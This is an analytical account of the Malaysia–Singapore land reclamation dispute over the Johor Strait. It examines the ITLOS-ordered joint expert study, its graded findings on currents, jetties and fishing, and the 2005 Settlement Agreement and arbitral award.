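Hiring a single contractor dealt with one of the main obstacles of the previous two years, which was that each government could dismiss the other's studies. Both would now argue from the same measurements and computer model. The disadvantage was that a mistake by DHI would affect everyone's conclusions. The four professors were the main safeguard against that, although both governments still had their older studies for comparison.

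In its promise about the revetment, Singapore had already described a study that both states would sponsor and fund, according to the case summary in *Chapter VII. Decisions and Advisory Opinions of International Tribunals*. In the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of Press Conference by Professor Tommy Koh* (2005), Koh put the cost of the experts and DHI at S$8 million but did not give each government's share. Including their other expenses, he thought the two sides had spent more than S$10 million on the dispute, possibly much more.

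The study was expensive for a study of any kind, but it cost only roughly 0.14 per cent of the contracts at the two sites, which came to about S$5,758 million. It also cost less than the tens of millions of dollars that Singapore had expected to lose if the works stopped.

### How officials took part

Each government appointed a liaison officer to deal with the experts. Malaysia chose Rosnani Ibarahim, the director-general of its Department of Environment. Singapore chose Cheong Koon Hean of the Ministry of National Development, who had spoken for Singapore in Hamburg. The two officers administered the DHI contract together, and each led a technical team of officials.

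Cheong told reporters in April 2005 that the teams included lawyers, engineers and marine specialists, and that it was sometimes hard for fifty people to talk together. When a discussion became difficult, she and Rosnani met over breakfast or a drink, just the two of them, to work out how to proceed. Koh called this "makan diplomacy", from the Malay word for eating. Cheong described their task as helping the professionals reach a common view that left both sides "comfortable enough to proceed".

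A Joint Working Group also met in Putrajaya, Malaysia's administrative capital. Chua (2013), in *Book on land reclamation dispute between Singapore and Malaysia launched*, recounts that one meeting ended very late, and that the Singaporean delegation's coach driver, who was overdue for another job, left the delegation, including Koh, at a petrol station in Johor.

Officials evidently stayed close to the study. The participants were less forthcoming about its formal procedures:

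- **Access to data.** The order required both states to exchange information regularly. Singapore's national development minister had promised to explain Area D to the experts, along with the measures that protected the surrounding water. In Singapore Government's *Joint Press Statement* (2005), which both governments issued, the experts thanked them for their cooperation. That suggests that neither government withheld anything important, though experts are unlikely to complain in a joint statement with their clients.
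- **Field work.** Cheong later objected that the findings on fishing were not conclusive because there had been "only one trial run". Neither she nor Koh mentioned visits to the works by the four professors.
- **Drafts.** Koh and Lin do not say whether the governments saw drafts or could comment on them, and neither did Yeo in parliament.

The missing information about drafts matters most because commenting on a draft lets a government correct factual mistakes but also press for milder wording. Since the liaison officers ran the contract and tried to keep both sides comfortable, officials probably saw something before November 2004.

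The public could read the final report. Jasni and colleagues write that both governments classified it as secret, but Yeo told parliament in May 2005 that Singapore had put it on two ministries' websites.

### Where the year went

Jasni and colleagues give only the month in which the experts were appointed. The two governments therefore took between 85 and 115 days after the order to appoint the group, or 23 to 31 per cent of the year that ITLOS had allowed.

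| Date | Event | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2003 | ITLOS makes its order | 0 |
| January 2004 | Governments appoint the four experts | 85–115 |
| 9 January 2004 | Initial reports on compliance fall due | 93 |
| 19 July 2004 | Arbitrators adopt their rules of procedure | 285 |
| 24 September 2004 | Governments send the interim report on Area D to ITLOS and the arbitrators | 352 |
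| 8 October 2004 | Original deadline for the full study | 366 |
| 19 October 2004 | Arbitrators extend the deadline to 8 November | 377 |
| 5 November 2004 | Experts submit the final report | 394 |
| 22 December 2004 | Experts present their findings to the governments | 441 |

The real share may have been higher. Koh and Lin do not date the agreement on the terms of reference or the hiring of DHI, and either could have come after the appointments. Koh referred in 2005 to a "13-month study", which is correct only if the count starts on the day of the order. The experts had nine or ten months, including the extension. That is a constraint for a study of currents and sediment, because winds and rainfall in the region change with the monsoons and measurements taken over less than a year may miss part of the cycle.

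The one-year period began immediately, but ITLOS had set no deadline for appointing the experts, so each week of negotiation left them a week less for the study. ITLOS could have saved some of this time by setting a deadline and having its President choose the experts if the governments missed it, much like the rule for filling empty seats on an arbitral panel. But a government might have trusted an expert less if it had not chosen him.

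The order set an inflexible one-year deadline. Eleven days after it passed, the arbitrators extended it to 8 November 2004 at the request of both governments. The late extension did no visible harm because both governments wanted the extra time, but it could have caused trouble if only one had. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which served as the arbitrators' registry, the governments sent the final report to the arbitrators on 8 November, and the experts formally completed their work with a presentation on 22 December.

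### An interim report near the end

ITLOS had asked for findings on Area D "as soon as possible" because infilling was continuing there. On 24 September 2004 the governments told ITLOS and the arbitrators that the experts had completed the interim report, and enclosed copies. The governments may have received it earlier. They sent the letters two weeks before the original deadline for the whole study and six weeks before the final report.

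By September 2004, an interim report could do little to guide temporary measures at Area D or the way Singapore carried out the works. The governments had gone about fifty weeks without a report, and the experts' interim advice could affect only a few weeks of infilling before their final advice arrived.

The delay probably had a technical cause. The effect of Area D on currents depends on the shape of the surrounding channels, so DHI would have needed a working model of much of the eastern strait before it could test this part of the reclamation. Once that model existed, most of the work for the final report was also well advanced. If so, DHI could not have given the judges the early answer they had asked for.

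The experts could still have given a more provisional opinion. Malaysia had the Delft report and a reviewed hydraulic model, and Singapore had its own hydraulic study. Four specialists could have compared these within weeks and advised whether parts of Area D should stay unfilled for now. Their opinion would have been less reliable than the final report, but it only needed to support a temporary decision. The order did not make clear whether ITLOS wanted a quick opinion like this or an early part of the full study.

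The interim report may have had smaller uses. It gave Singapore several weeks' notice of the experts' thinking about its most contested site, and the arbitrators already had a report on Area D when they considered whether to allow more time for the rest.

Judge Lucky had proposed stopping the infilling until a joint body reported, which it was to do within three months. But three months after the order, the governments were only just appointing their experts. His halt would have either lasted much longer than he intended or made Singapore far keener to finish the negotiations quickly. Judge Cot proposed stopping the infilling at Area D until the results were known, which would have taken about thirteen months.

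### Area D while the experts worked

The day after the order, according to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript, Mah Bow Tan said contractors were using Area D to dispose of soft soil and marine clay from the reclamation and from building projects on the main island, including metro lines and a deep sewage tunnel. Singapore planned to fill the area with sand later.

This helps explain why Singapore had refused to leave Area D unfilled. A pause would have affected building projects across the island, because their contractors would have needed somewhere else to put the clay. But any clay dumped in the meantime might have to be removed if the experts recommended a different shoreline.

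Mah said that the works would go on as scheduled, neither faster nor slower. Checking whether they did would require a public record of how much material went into Area D over the next thirteen months. The later documents do show that Singapore kept its promise about the revetment, which was easy to keep because the revetment was not due for completion until around 2008. The Settlement Agreement refers to the "existing" sheet piles on the eastern side of Area D, which Singapore still intended to replace with a revetment. Yeo told parliament that May that Singapore had not yet finalised the detailed design of the area where the experts wanted a change. The shoreline that mattered most to Malaysia could therefore still be changed when the experts finished.

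There is no sign that the governments agreed on temporary measures for Area D. The arbitrators' award begins with a list of the main steps in the case, which includes the interim report and the extension but no such agreement or order to suspend work. The list is short and could have left out an informal arrangement between officials, but it would almost certainly have included a formal suspension. Malaysia could also have asked the arbitrators for stronger measures after they were appointed, as Jayakumar had acknowledged, but the award records no such request.

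The order required the governments only to consult "with a view to" agreement, so a failure to agree would not by itself have breached it. It is harder to tell whether they consulted seriously. The arbitrators also did not mention the initial reports on compliance that were due on 9 January 2004. The heading above the award lists compliance with the ITLOS order among its subjects, but the arbitrators made no finding on it, and by September 2005 neither government wanted one.

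### The arbitration waits

The President of ITLOS appointed the last three arbitrators on 9 October 2003 (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, 2004). At the time, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2003) expected a hearing on the merits before them, but it never took place.

Yeo told parliament that the joint study and the arbitration had been parallel processes. Because the arbitration depended on the study's results, Malaysia and Singapore agreed to suspend it until the study was complete. This spared them from writing long pleadings about facts the experts were still investigating, and from continuing to attack each other's evidence in public while their officials were trying to run the study together.

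During the suspension, the arbitrators consulted the two governments about procedure, adopted their rules in July 2004 and extended the experts' deadline in October. That they took more than nine months to adopt the rules partly supports ITLOS's decision to look beyond the date on which the panel came into existence, although they had little reason to hurry while the case was suspended.

### Could the experts be independent?

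ITLOS had ordered a group of independent experts, and each government chose half of its members. Falconer's position was the most awkward, because he had testified for Malaysia in the ITLOS proceedings and was now co-chairing a group that had to decide whether Malaysia's fears were justified. A court looking for a neutral expert would normally pass over someone who had already testified for one side, because he might want to defend his testimony.

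The equal numbers limited the damage any such loyalty could do. A majority of the four experts required three votes, so no finding could pass without support from at least one expert on each side. A neutral fifth member would have guaranteed a result, but could have joined one side's two experts to outvote the other two. The losing government could then have blamed the fifth member and gone back to its own studies. With four experts, the risk was a two-two split, which would have left the dispute roughly where it was in August 2003, after another year of infilling and S$8 million in costs.

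All four experts signed the same report instead of splitting. Koh and Lin write that this made it difficult for either government to refuse the report as a basis for negotiation. Falconer's past role made his signature more useful in Malaysia, because the group found no major impacts and he could hardly be accused of favouring Singapore. The signatures of d'Angremond and Kamphuis were likewise more useful in Singapore, because the two could hardly be accused of favouring Malaysia and the recommendations required Singapore to change its plans.

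However, the experts' unanimity is stronger evidence that the findings were acceptable than that they were accurate. Four experts who want to avoid a split may settle on wording that none of them would have chosen alone. Cheong said in April 2005 that Singapore could not agree completely with every part of the study, and guessed that her Malaysian colleagues would say the same. Either a fair scientific judgment or a skilful compromise could produce that reaction.

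The arrangement also protected each government's interests against the other better than it protected anyone else's. Fishermen in the strait, for example, had no part in choosing the experts and had to rely on Malaysia to press their case.

It is hard to know how much the design of the group contributed to the experts' agreement. Koh and Lin credit the experts' collegial relations and the rapport between the liaison officers, and Yeo said that relations between the two countries improved during the study. Most of the testimony comes from Singaporean officials who were pleased with the settlement. But Jasni and colleagues, who included one of Malaysia's experts from Hamburg and thought Malaysia's case had been very strong, also concluded that the study had gone well and professionally.

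## What the experts found

In their report, *Impact of Singapore Land Reclamations*, the four professors found that the reclamation had 57 effects on the strait, none of them major. They graded 40 as slight and the other 17 as minor to moderate. They recommended that Singapore change the shape of Area D.

Yeo gave these totals to Singapore's parliament in May 2005. Jasni and colleagues, who cite the report directly, repeat them and add findings on currents, waves and jetties that Yeo left out. Yeo was a Singaporean minister and one of the Malaysian authors had been Malaysia's principal expert in Hamburg, so the figures they share are fairly reliable. The reasons for the recommendations come mostly from Cheong, Singapore's liaison officer, and from *Reclamation works* by Lim (2005), a Straits Times journalist.

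### Comparing two coastlines

The experts had to determine what harm the works had already done and what harm they would do once complete. Both were difficult to measure directly, because the strait had not been in its original condition since the works began in 2000, and much of the new land had not been built yet.

Coastal engineers deal with this by building a computer model in which they can change the coastline. They usually work in this order:

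1. **Baseline.** Surveyors map the seabed and record tides, currents, waves and suspended sediment. For the years before construction they need old charts and earlier measurements.
2. **Flow model.** Modellers divide the strait into thousands of small cells. For each cell, at short intervals, the computer calculates how much water flows in and out, allowing for the slope of the surface and the drag of the bed. If more water enters than leaves, the level in that cell rises.
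3. **Field checks.** The modellers compare the calculated currents with measured ones and adjust uncertain values, such as the roughness of the bed, until the two agree. They then test the model against measurements that they did not use for the adjustment.
4. **Sediment model.** From the calculated currents, they estimate where the bed will erode and where silt will settle.
5. **Comparison.** They run the same tides through the old coastline and the new one. Since nothing else differs between the two runs, any change in the result comes from the reclamation.
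6. **Grading.** Specialists judge how much each change matters.

Several of these steps appear in the accounts of the joint study. Jasni and colleagues mention DHI's field work, Yeo mentions the mathematical models, and Lim mentions a comparison with the speed of currents before the reclamation. None gives the model's margin of error, which is a serious gap because a forecast that a current will speed up by a tenth means much less if the model is itself off by a tenth.

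The comparison of two model runs also explains why Yeo described a "slight" impact as one that the models could detect but that people were unlikely to detect in the field. If the works sped up a current by one centimetre per second, two runs with identical tides would show the difference clearly. A meter in the water would not, because the current it measures rises, stops and reverses with every tide and also varies with the wind and rain.

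"Slight" describes both whether instruments can detect a change and how much harm it does. A change too small to measure is unlikely to damage a jetty within a year, but it can move a lot of mud if it continues for several decades. Some of the 40 slight impacts may also have been errors in the model rather than real changes.

### Counting and grading the impacts

The officials, Koh and Yeo, both said that the experts had identified 57 impacts. Lim writes instead that the experts listed 57 categories to study, including fishing, navigational safety and the movement of sediment, and then graded the change in each. If Lim is right, the experts found at least a slight change in every category they had set out to study.

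Forty of the 57 impacts the experts listed (70 per cent) were slight. That percentage is a poor measure of how badly the works affected the strait as a whole, because the number of impacts depends on how finely the experts divided up the subject. For example, counting the current in two channels separately would add an impact to the list without changing anything in the water.

Jasni and colleagues report that 14 impacts came directly from changes in the speed of the current, and that slowing the current would reduce them. They seem to mean 14 of the 17 larger impacts, which would be 82 per cent. *Reclamation dispute between Singapore and Malaysia resolved* (2005), a blog post that quotes a news report from the time, similarly attributes almost all the impacts to changed currents or waves, and says most would shrink or disappear if Singapore reduced those changes. This was probably the experts'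 most useful finding, because it meant that one change to the shoreline could deal with most of the problems at once.

The accounts are much less clear about the upper end of the scale. Lim writes that the 17 larger impacts were big enough to measure in the environment. But Lim, Yeo, and Jasni and colleagues don't explain how much worse than moderate an impact had to be for the experts to call it major. Singapore's case came to depend heavily on the word "major".

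A later Singaporean assessment shows how such a scale can work. PUB, Singapore's national water agency, used a method called the Rapid Impact Assessment Matrix to grade the effects of a floating solar project. Assessors score each effect on its importance, magnitude, permanence, recoverability and cumulative character. In the usual form of the method, they combine the scores like this:

Score = importance × magnitude × (permanence + recoverability + cumulative character)

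On PUB's scale, a score of 7 to 36 is slight, 37 to 80 minor, 81 to 115 moderate and 116 to 180 major, with a minus sign for harm. An effect with an importance of 4, a magnitude of 2 and a 2 on each of the other three criteria scores 4 × 2 × (2 + 2 + 2) = 48, which is minor. Doubling the magnitude raises the score to 96, which is moderate.

The four professors may have graded their impacts quite differently, but the example shows how wide a range of impacts can fall below "major". It also shows how much a grade depends on judgments that can't be made by measuring currents, such as how important a naval jetty is. If the professors' scale was similar, a moderate impact could be large enough to justify rebuilding a shoreline, which they recommended.

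### From a narrower channel to a damaged jetty

Calder Harbour is the channel between Area D and the Malaysian shore, where Malaysia has a naval base at Pularek. The effects on this channel show how the experts' findings are related.

The sheet piles around Area D had narrowed the channel, so the tide ran faster and dragged harder on the seabed. Sand and mud start to move only when the drag passes a threshold, which depends on the size of the grains and how firmly they stick together. A modest increase in speed may therefore start steady erosion in one place but not in another. Jetties are especially vulnerable because water speeds up as it passes each pile, and some of it flows down the front of the pile and digs into the bed. As the hole deepens, the pile has less ground to hold it, and the structure above can crack or tilt.

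According to Jasni and colleagues, the experts confirmed erosion at two Malaysian jetties, Pularek and Tanjung Belungkor. They also confirmed that parts of the jetties were already in disrepair before the reclamation began, so Singapore's works could not have caused all of the damage. Jasni and colleagues do not say how much of the damage the experts attributed to the works. This would have been difficult to work out in 2004 without an older survey of the bed around the piles, because a model can estimate how much faster water flows past a pile than it did before the works, but not how deep the hole beside the pile was in 1999.

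The experts' main remedy was to widen the channel again. Singapore would cut back the planned eastern shore of Area D, a change that became known as the "bite". Lim writes that this would keep maximum current speeds no more than 10% above their level before the reclamation.

Flow equals cross-sectional area times speed (Q = A × v). To carry the same flow at no more than 1.1 times the old speed, as that target required, the channel needs at least roughly 91 per cent of its old cross-section (1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.91). The experts were apparently willing to let Singapore keep about 9 per cent of it filled. But drag grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a current a tenth faster drags on the bed about a fifth harder (1.1² = 1.21).

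This may be one reason the experts recommended protecting the jetties as well as widening the channel. The bite would also take years to build, and slowing the water would not fill holes the current had already dug.

Koh left out the remaining tenth when he spoke to reporters in April 2005. According to the transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said the current would return to its earlier speed once the bite was complete and that "the problem will disappear". Cheong was more accurate at the same press conference, saying that currents would return "more or less to the original speeds".

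### The seven recommendations

Yeo told parliament that the experts had made seven recommendations, but he did not list them. The Settlement Agreement sets out the recommendations under six headings and covers environmental monitoring in a separate part. Monitoring is probably the seventh, although the experts may instead have counted the two jetties separately.

| Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|
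| Reshape Area D, with a "bite" out of its eastern shore and a "nose" at its southern tip | The bite widens Calder Harbour and slows the current. The nose makes up for the lost land and smooths the flow |
| Dredge the bite to keep it at least 12 metres deep | Silt tends to settle where water slows down, and a shallower bite would carry less water |
| Round off Changi Finger, an outcrop on Singapore's main island | A smoother shore prevents eddies in a channel that the Tekong works make narrower |
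| Replace the sheet piles at Area D with a stone revetment | Sloping stone absorbs waves that a vertical wall reflects into Calder Harbour |
| Protect the jetties at Tanjung Belungkor and Pularek from scour | The experts had confirmed erosion at both |
| Compensate Malaysian fishermen | The fishermen face smaller catches and higher costs until the current slows |
| Monitor water quality, ecology and the shape of the seabed | The strait may respond slowly, and later measurements can correct the forecasts |

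Cheong, Lim, and Jasni and colleagues gave most of these reasons. The reasons for dredging and monitoring are the usual engineering ones.

Cheong explained that the experts understood Singapore's need for land and suggested the nose to replace what it would lose to the bite. Jasni and colleagues say the nose would help water flow in and out along Calder Harbour and Kuala Johor. Both explanations could be true. But if Cheong was right, the experts were already considering what Singapore would accept, and had moved some way from measuring environmental effects towards designing a settlement.

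The three accounts also differ on Changi Finger, which was left over from earlier reclamation near the airport. Jasni and colleagues write that it sped up the current in Kuala Johor enough to affect shipping. Cheong told reporters that there was "no navigational safety concern there" and that the experts only wanted to prevent an eddy. Lim writes that rounding it off would make navigation safer, which is compatible with either account, since a channel can become safer without having been dangerous before. The disagreement between Jasni and Cheong mattered because danger to ships was one of Malaysia's main complaints.

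In Hamburg, both governments had assumed that the revetment should be delayed. In their recommendation about the sheet piles, the experts instead wanted Singapore to build it, along a different line. Jasni and colleagues report that the experts found the temporary wall had increased wave action in Calder Harbour, which supports Malaysia's 2003 allegation.

This finding also weakens the case for a long halt to the works. If ITLOS had stopped all work at Area D, or only the infilling, the wall would have stayed in place and kept reflecting waves at the Malaysian shore.

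None of the recommended engineering works was at Tuas. Jasni and colleagues write that the experts found impacts from both sites. They also write that Malaysia had complained in Hamburg of damaged jetties at Tanjung Belungkor and at Tanjung Piai, near the western end of the strait. The absence of any remedy in the west suggests that the experts found little there that needed one. It also fits ITLOS's decision not to order interim measures at Tuas.

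### One fishing trial

Malaysia had argued that the works were driving fish from their usual grounds and that small-scale fishermen could no longer make their normal catch. The experts' evidence on this point was weak because it came from the single trial run that Cheong criticised.

A single fishing trial is weak evidence because catches vary with the tide, the season, the equipment and luck. A convincing test would need repeated fishing both close to the works and well away from them, before and after construction. If catches fell near Tekong and held steady elsewhere, the works would be a likely cause. By 2004 it was too late to collect the data from before construction, so the comparison would have depended on someone having kept good records of earlier catches.

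But the trial's weakness helped Singapore less than Cheong implied, because a single trial that cannot prove a loss also cannot show that the fishermen were unharmed. Singapore had begun building without studying the effects on Malaysian waters, so it had no better evidence to offer.

Koh explained that the compensation covered both the fishermen's smaller catches and the extra expense of running boats in stronger currents. The experts had much better evidence about the currents than about the catches, and a boat pushing against faster water burns more fuel whether or not the fish have moved. The number of fishermen affected was less certain, since the two governments took it from Malaysian data.

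### How each country read the report

Singapore's officials focused on the words "no major impacts". Yeo called this a "very significant finding" and reminded parliament that all four experts had agreed on it. In a second article in the Straits Times, Lim (2005) contrasted the finding with Malaysia's claim that the works were causing "serious and irreversible damage to the marine environment".

The findings contradict that claim for damage up to 2004. If the works had been destroying the strait's marine life, four specialists with a large budget and access to both shores should have noticed, and the two Malaysia chose had no reason to hide it. The experts also thought that fairly ordinary engineering could reduce the harm they did find, which is hard to reconcile with the word "irreversible".

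Singapore's officials went further than this. Koh told reporters that the works had not caused any "serious" impact, and that the experts' measures would "eliminate" the 17 larger impacts. Yeo said only that the measures would "alleviate" the impacts, which is closer to the target, since it left currents up to a tenth faster than before. In her article on the recommendations, Lim wrote that the findings were consistent with Singapore's own studies, which had predicted no significant impact. This is only partly right, because Singapore's engineers had been correct that there would be no disaster, but the experts thought Singapore should change the shoreline the engineers had planned.

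Singapore's summary nevertheless spread widely. A 2005 American diplomatic cable, published by Scoop, reported that the works presented "no major environmental ramifications". The Malaysian government did little to offer a different version. Its foreign minister called the settlement a "milestone" in relations between the two countries when it was signed, according to Malaysiakini's *M'sia, S'pore welcome new era of warm ties after landmark agreement*. The two governments' *Joint Press Statement on the Case concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2005) referred to "various mitigating measures", a phrase that let each side decide how serious the effects had been.

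Jasni and colleagues put the Malaysian case more strongly ten years later. They accept Yeo's totals, which include no major impacts, but conclude that the experts confirmed what Malaysia had said from the start. In their view, the works had polluted Malaysian waters and interfered with shipping in the strait, so Malaysia had a very strong case for interim measures.

Some of Malaysia's complaints were well founded. The experts confirmed that the works had affected the currents, the waves in Calder Harbour and the shore around two jetties. They proposed the largest changes at Area D, where Malaysia had most wanted Singapore to pause. Malaysia's complaints about physical effects were plainly more than a pretext for holding back a rival port.

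The claim about pollution has less support. Jasni and colleagues list six general findings from the report, none of which is about water quality or sediment plumes. Their evidence on shipping is better but still limited, because it is mostly the disputed point about Changi Finger and the general finding that currents had become faster.

Their conclusion about interim measures does not follow from the findings either. To get the immediate halt it requested, Malaysia had to show a risk of serious or irreparable harm occurring before the arbitrators could act. The experts found minor and moderate effects that Singapore could reduce by changing an unfinished shoreline, which is well short of that standard. But ITLOS had said it could not exclude adverse effects of this kind, so the report supports the order for a study better than it supports Malaysia's request to stop the works.

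Jasni and colleagues also accuse Koh of contradicting himself, because he had insisted in 2003 that the works caused no harm and then acknowledged 17 impacts. But Singapore's written position before the hearing was only that there would be no *significant* effect on Malaysia. It could still defend that position after the report if it did not consider a moderate impact significant.

The duty to assess a project under article 206 of UNCLOS depends partly on whether a state can expect "significant and harmful changes". The experts were engineers grading physical effects, and "major" was their own category, so an impact they rated below major could still be significant under the treaty.

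Koh, Cheong and Lionel Yee, another member of Singapore's legal team, later wrote in their book that the dispute had been about "questions of fact more than questions of law". That fairly describes the argument over currents and jetties, but not Malaysia's complaint that Singapore should have studied the Malaysian side of the strait before it started to build. Whether Singapore had that duty depended on what it had reason to expect in 2000, so the question would have remained open even if the experts had found no harm in 2004.

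## The settlement of 2005 and what followed in the strait

The two governments accepted the experts' recommendations rather than put that question to the arbitrators. They agreed on a draft settlement on 9 January 2005 and signed it on 26 April.

### Three rounds of talks

The talks began in Singapore on 22 December 2004, the day the experts presented their findings, and continued the next day. The delegations then travelled to The Hague, where they were due to meet the arbitrators on 10 January. They negotiated at the Malaysian embassy from 7 January and reached an agreement *ad referendum* on the 9th, meaning that the negotiators accepted the text but either government could still reject it. The governments said in a joint statement that day that Singapore had proposed asking the arbitrators to turn the settlement into an award, and that Malaysia agreed in principle.

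Koh and Lin recount that the two agents, Koh and Ahmad Fuzi Abdul Razak of Malaysia's foreign ministry, took turns reading out a joint statement at the Peace Palace the next day. The Permanent Court of Arbitration then announced that the arbitrators would take no further action for the time being.

On 10 January the two governments appeared before the arbitrators, not ITLOS, and the arbitrators ordered nothing. Jasni and colleagues wrongly write that the ITLOS judges, having received the experts' report, ordered the governments that day to carry out its recommendations, protect navigation and set up a way to cooperate. The three parts of this supposed order match the first three parts of the Settlement Agreement, so Jasni and colleagues probably mistook the agreement for a judgment. The mistake makes Singapore's concessions look like a defeat in court. Citing a Malaysian parliamentary record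 from 2014, they also trace the duty to negotiate over Point 20 to the order, but that duty too came from the governments' agreement.

The two sides had told the arbitrators that they expected Malaysia's government to approve the draft within a month. Malaysia then asked for a third round of talks, which took place in Singapore on 7 and 8 February according to the award, or a day later according to Koh and Lin. Jasni and colleagues write that the governments made some amendments during the talks, but do not say what they were. The public could not compare the draft with the final text because the governments had released no details in January, when Jayakumar called the deal "fair" and "balanced" (The Straits Times' *Reclamation dispute* (2005)).

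### The terms

Most of the terms came from the experts. The governments added the sums of money, the arrangements for monitoring and everything about the boundary.

| Subject | Term | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Shoreline of Area D | Singapore changes its final design to include the "bite" and the "nose" | Experts, with a chart that the governments finalised |
| Depth of the bite | Singapore dredges to keep it 12 metres below chart datum, the low-tide level from which sea charts measure depth | Experts |
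| Changi Finger | Singapore rounds it off before completing the south-western bank of Area D, or up to 12 months afterwards if the earlier date is impractical or much more expensive | Experts |
| Revetment | Singapore replaces the sheet piles within 70 months, if it has the resources | Experts |
| Tanjung Belungkor jetty | Singapore pays S$300,000 for protection against scour | Experts for the works, governments for the sum |
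| Pularek jetty | Malaysia pays for the same protection | Experts for the works, governments for who pays |
| Fishermen | Singapore pays RM 374,400, or RM 5,200 each for 72 people | Experts for the principle, governments for the sum |
| Navigation | Singapore reassures Malaysia that ships will still pass safely | An assurance that Singapore had already given in 2003 |
| Monitoring | Each state monitors its own side and reports to an existing joint committee | Experts for the monitoring, governments for the committee |
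| Maritime boundary | The two states negotiate later | Governments |

The engineering terms gave Singapore some leeway. Singapore had to change its design for Area D, but the agreement set no separate date for finishing the bite. The only fixed period was the 70 months for the revetment, which ran until February 2011. Even there, Singapore said only that it "intends" to replace the sheet piles, subject to the availability of resources, and that it would "endeavour" to start with the bite. The date for Changi Finger depended on Singapore's own progress at Area D, so a long delay there would have postponed that date too.

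Malaysia probably accepted this because Singapore had its own reasons to finish. Singapore wanted the land, and it could not use the eastern edge of Area D properly while temporary steel piles held it up. But Malaysia would get the benefit of a wider channel with slower currents only when Singapore found it convenient to build.

The agreement gave Singapore no new right to reclaim land. Malaysia had accepted from the start that Singapore could build in its own waters, and after the settlement Malaysia could still object to a new project. An American embassy cable, in Scoop's *Cablegate*, reported that Malaysia would grant Singapore the right to reclaim as much as it needed within its territorial waters, but the agreement's text contains no such grant.

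### Small payments, expensive study

Singapore's two payments came to about S$462,300 at the exchange rate Lim gave for the fishermen's money. The experts and DHI cost the two governments S$8 million, about 17 times as much. Divided equally among the 72 fishermen, that sum would have been more than S$110,000 each.

That comparison makes the study look more wasteful than it was. The main remedy was a different shoreline, and neither government published the cost of dredging the bite, keeping it deep and building the nose. The study also helped end a dispute over contracts worth billions of dollars. Still, little of the money went to the people with the most direct complaint.

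Koh did not give the figures used to calculate the fishermen's sum, which depended partly on how long officials expected the faster currents to last. If they assumed the full 70 months, RM 5,200 per fisherman comes to about RM 74 a month.

The payment was also final. Singapore paid the Malaysian government a lump sum to distribute as "full compensation". If the bite took longer than the officials had assumed, the fishermen or their own government would bear the extra loss.

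Koh and Cheong did not tell reporters why Singapore paid for one jetty and Malaysia for the other. Since some of the damage was older than the works, dividing the cost roughly was easier than working out Singapore's share of each crack. Malaysia may also have preferred to keep control of the work at Pularek, its naval base.

### Committees and confidentiality

The governments gave the monitoring to an existing body, the Malaysia-Singapore Joint Committee on the Environment, and widened its remit to cover water quality, ecology and morphology (the shape of the seabed and shore) in the Johor Strait. For shipping, they used the regular operational meeting between the two port authorities. The only change to that meeting was that a federal Malaysian official would replace a Johor official as co-chair, which gave Malaysia's national government a direct part in talks about the channel.

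Using existing committees was quick and cheap, and officials could raise a problem without starting a formal dispute. Both governments could now bring the committees the kind of requests that had produced no results in 2002.

However, each state undertook to monitor its "respective" environment separately, without a shared contractor like DHI. If their readings differed, they would again have to compare rival data.

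Paragraph 12 also requires each government to keep secret any documents and data it receives through the two committees. Governments share sensitive information more readily when it will stay secret, and part of this strait borders a naval base and a military training area. But progress reports on the experts' recommendations go through the same committees, so fishermen, scientists and journalists cannot use those reports to check whether Singapore did what it promised.

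### What the award added

On 18 May 2005 the two governments asked the arbitrators to turn the agreement into an award. The arbitrators did so on 1 September. They based their jurisdiction on the joint request, attached the agreement word for word, split the tribunal's expenses equally and ended the case. They did not decide whether Singapore had broken UNCLOS, or whether Malaysia had been right to start the arbitration when it did.

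The Settlement Agreement bound both states from the day they signed it, but the award gave Malaysia a better way to enforce it. Under Annex VII of UNCLOS, either side can take a disagreement about the meaning or implementation of an award back to the tribunal that made it. Without an award, Malaysia might have had to begin a new case and argue about jurisdiction again. This protection was useful to Malaysia, which was still waiting for most of the agreement's benefits, so it is striking that Singapore proposed the award.

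The award could not make the settlement's vague promises more definite, so a tribunal asked to enforce the revetment deadline would still have had to decide whether Singapore had the resources to meet it. The award also ended the 2003 ITLOS order directing Singapore to avoid serious harm to the marine environment, because that order applied only until the arbitrators decided the case. Singapore's ordinary duties under UNCLOS continued.

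### Why they settled

Yeo told parliament that the main reason for the settlement was that the experts had unanimously found no major impact. He also mentioned that relations between the two countries had improved, that Singapore had not finished designing the shoreline, and that the payments were very small compared with the cost of a full arbitration.

Koh attributed the settlement mainly to politics. When a reporter asked him on the day of the signing whether political will or manageable technical problems had made the difference, he credited the two countries' leaders and a "new atmosphere", according to the transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He, Cheong and Yee later wrote in their book that the state of relations was an important, "perhaps even decisive", influence on the outcome. The Straits Times published that passage in August 2013.

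The dates make it hard to separate the effect of the ITLOS order from that of Malaysia's change of prime minister. Mahathir retired at the end of October 2003, about three weeks after the order, so almost all the work of setting up and running the study took place under his successor, Abdullah Badawi. Malaysiakini reported that negotiations had reached a deadlock under Mahathir in 2002 and that Abdullah was more diplomatic. In *Welcome Remarks by Minister George Yeo at the Signing Ceremony*, Yeo (2005) dated the new spirit of cooperation to the previous year and a half, which fits both explanations equally well. Koh and Lin doubted that the case would have ended amicably if Mahathir had stayed.

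In point 20, the same officials, on the same good terms and in the same weeks, decided not to negotiate over the boundary, which the experts had not studied. Friendly relations were therefore not enough to settle everything. This is only a partial test, because boundaries are harder to compromise on. Any water one state gains is lost to the other, whereas the nose could make up for land that Singapore lost to the bite.

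*International Law and the Peaceful Resolution of Disputes*, an article in the *Asian Journal of International Law*, uses the case to show how negotiations stall when the parties cannot agree on the facts. That is a fair description of 2003. But agreeing on the facts helped so much in 2005 partly because Singapore could act on them without giving up much. If the four experts had unanimously told Singapore to give up Area D, it would have lost a large piece of planned land and its dumping ground for clay. Yeo could hardly then have told parliament, as he did, that Singapore had "no difficulty" in accepting the recommendations.

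There is less evidence about Malaysia's reasons, because most of the officials who have written about the settlement are Singaporean. Koh, Cheong and Yee, writing from the Singaporean side, speculate that Mahathir may have received optimistic advice from foreign lawyers about his chances in Hamburg.

Malaysia had sound reasons to settle no matter who was prime minister. Two experts it had chosen had signed a report that found no major impacts, so it had little chance of persuading the arbitrators to stop the works. The settlement promised a wider Calder Harbour, which the arbitrators might not have ordered. In return, Malaysia gave up its claim that Singapore should have studied the Malaysian side of the strait before building.

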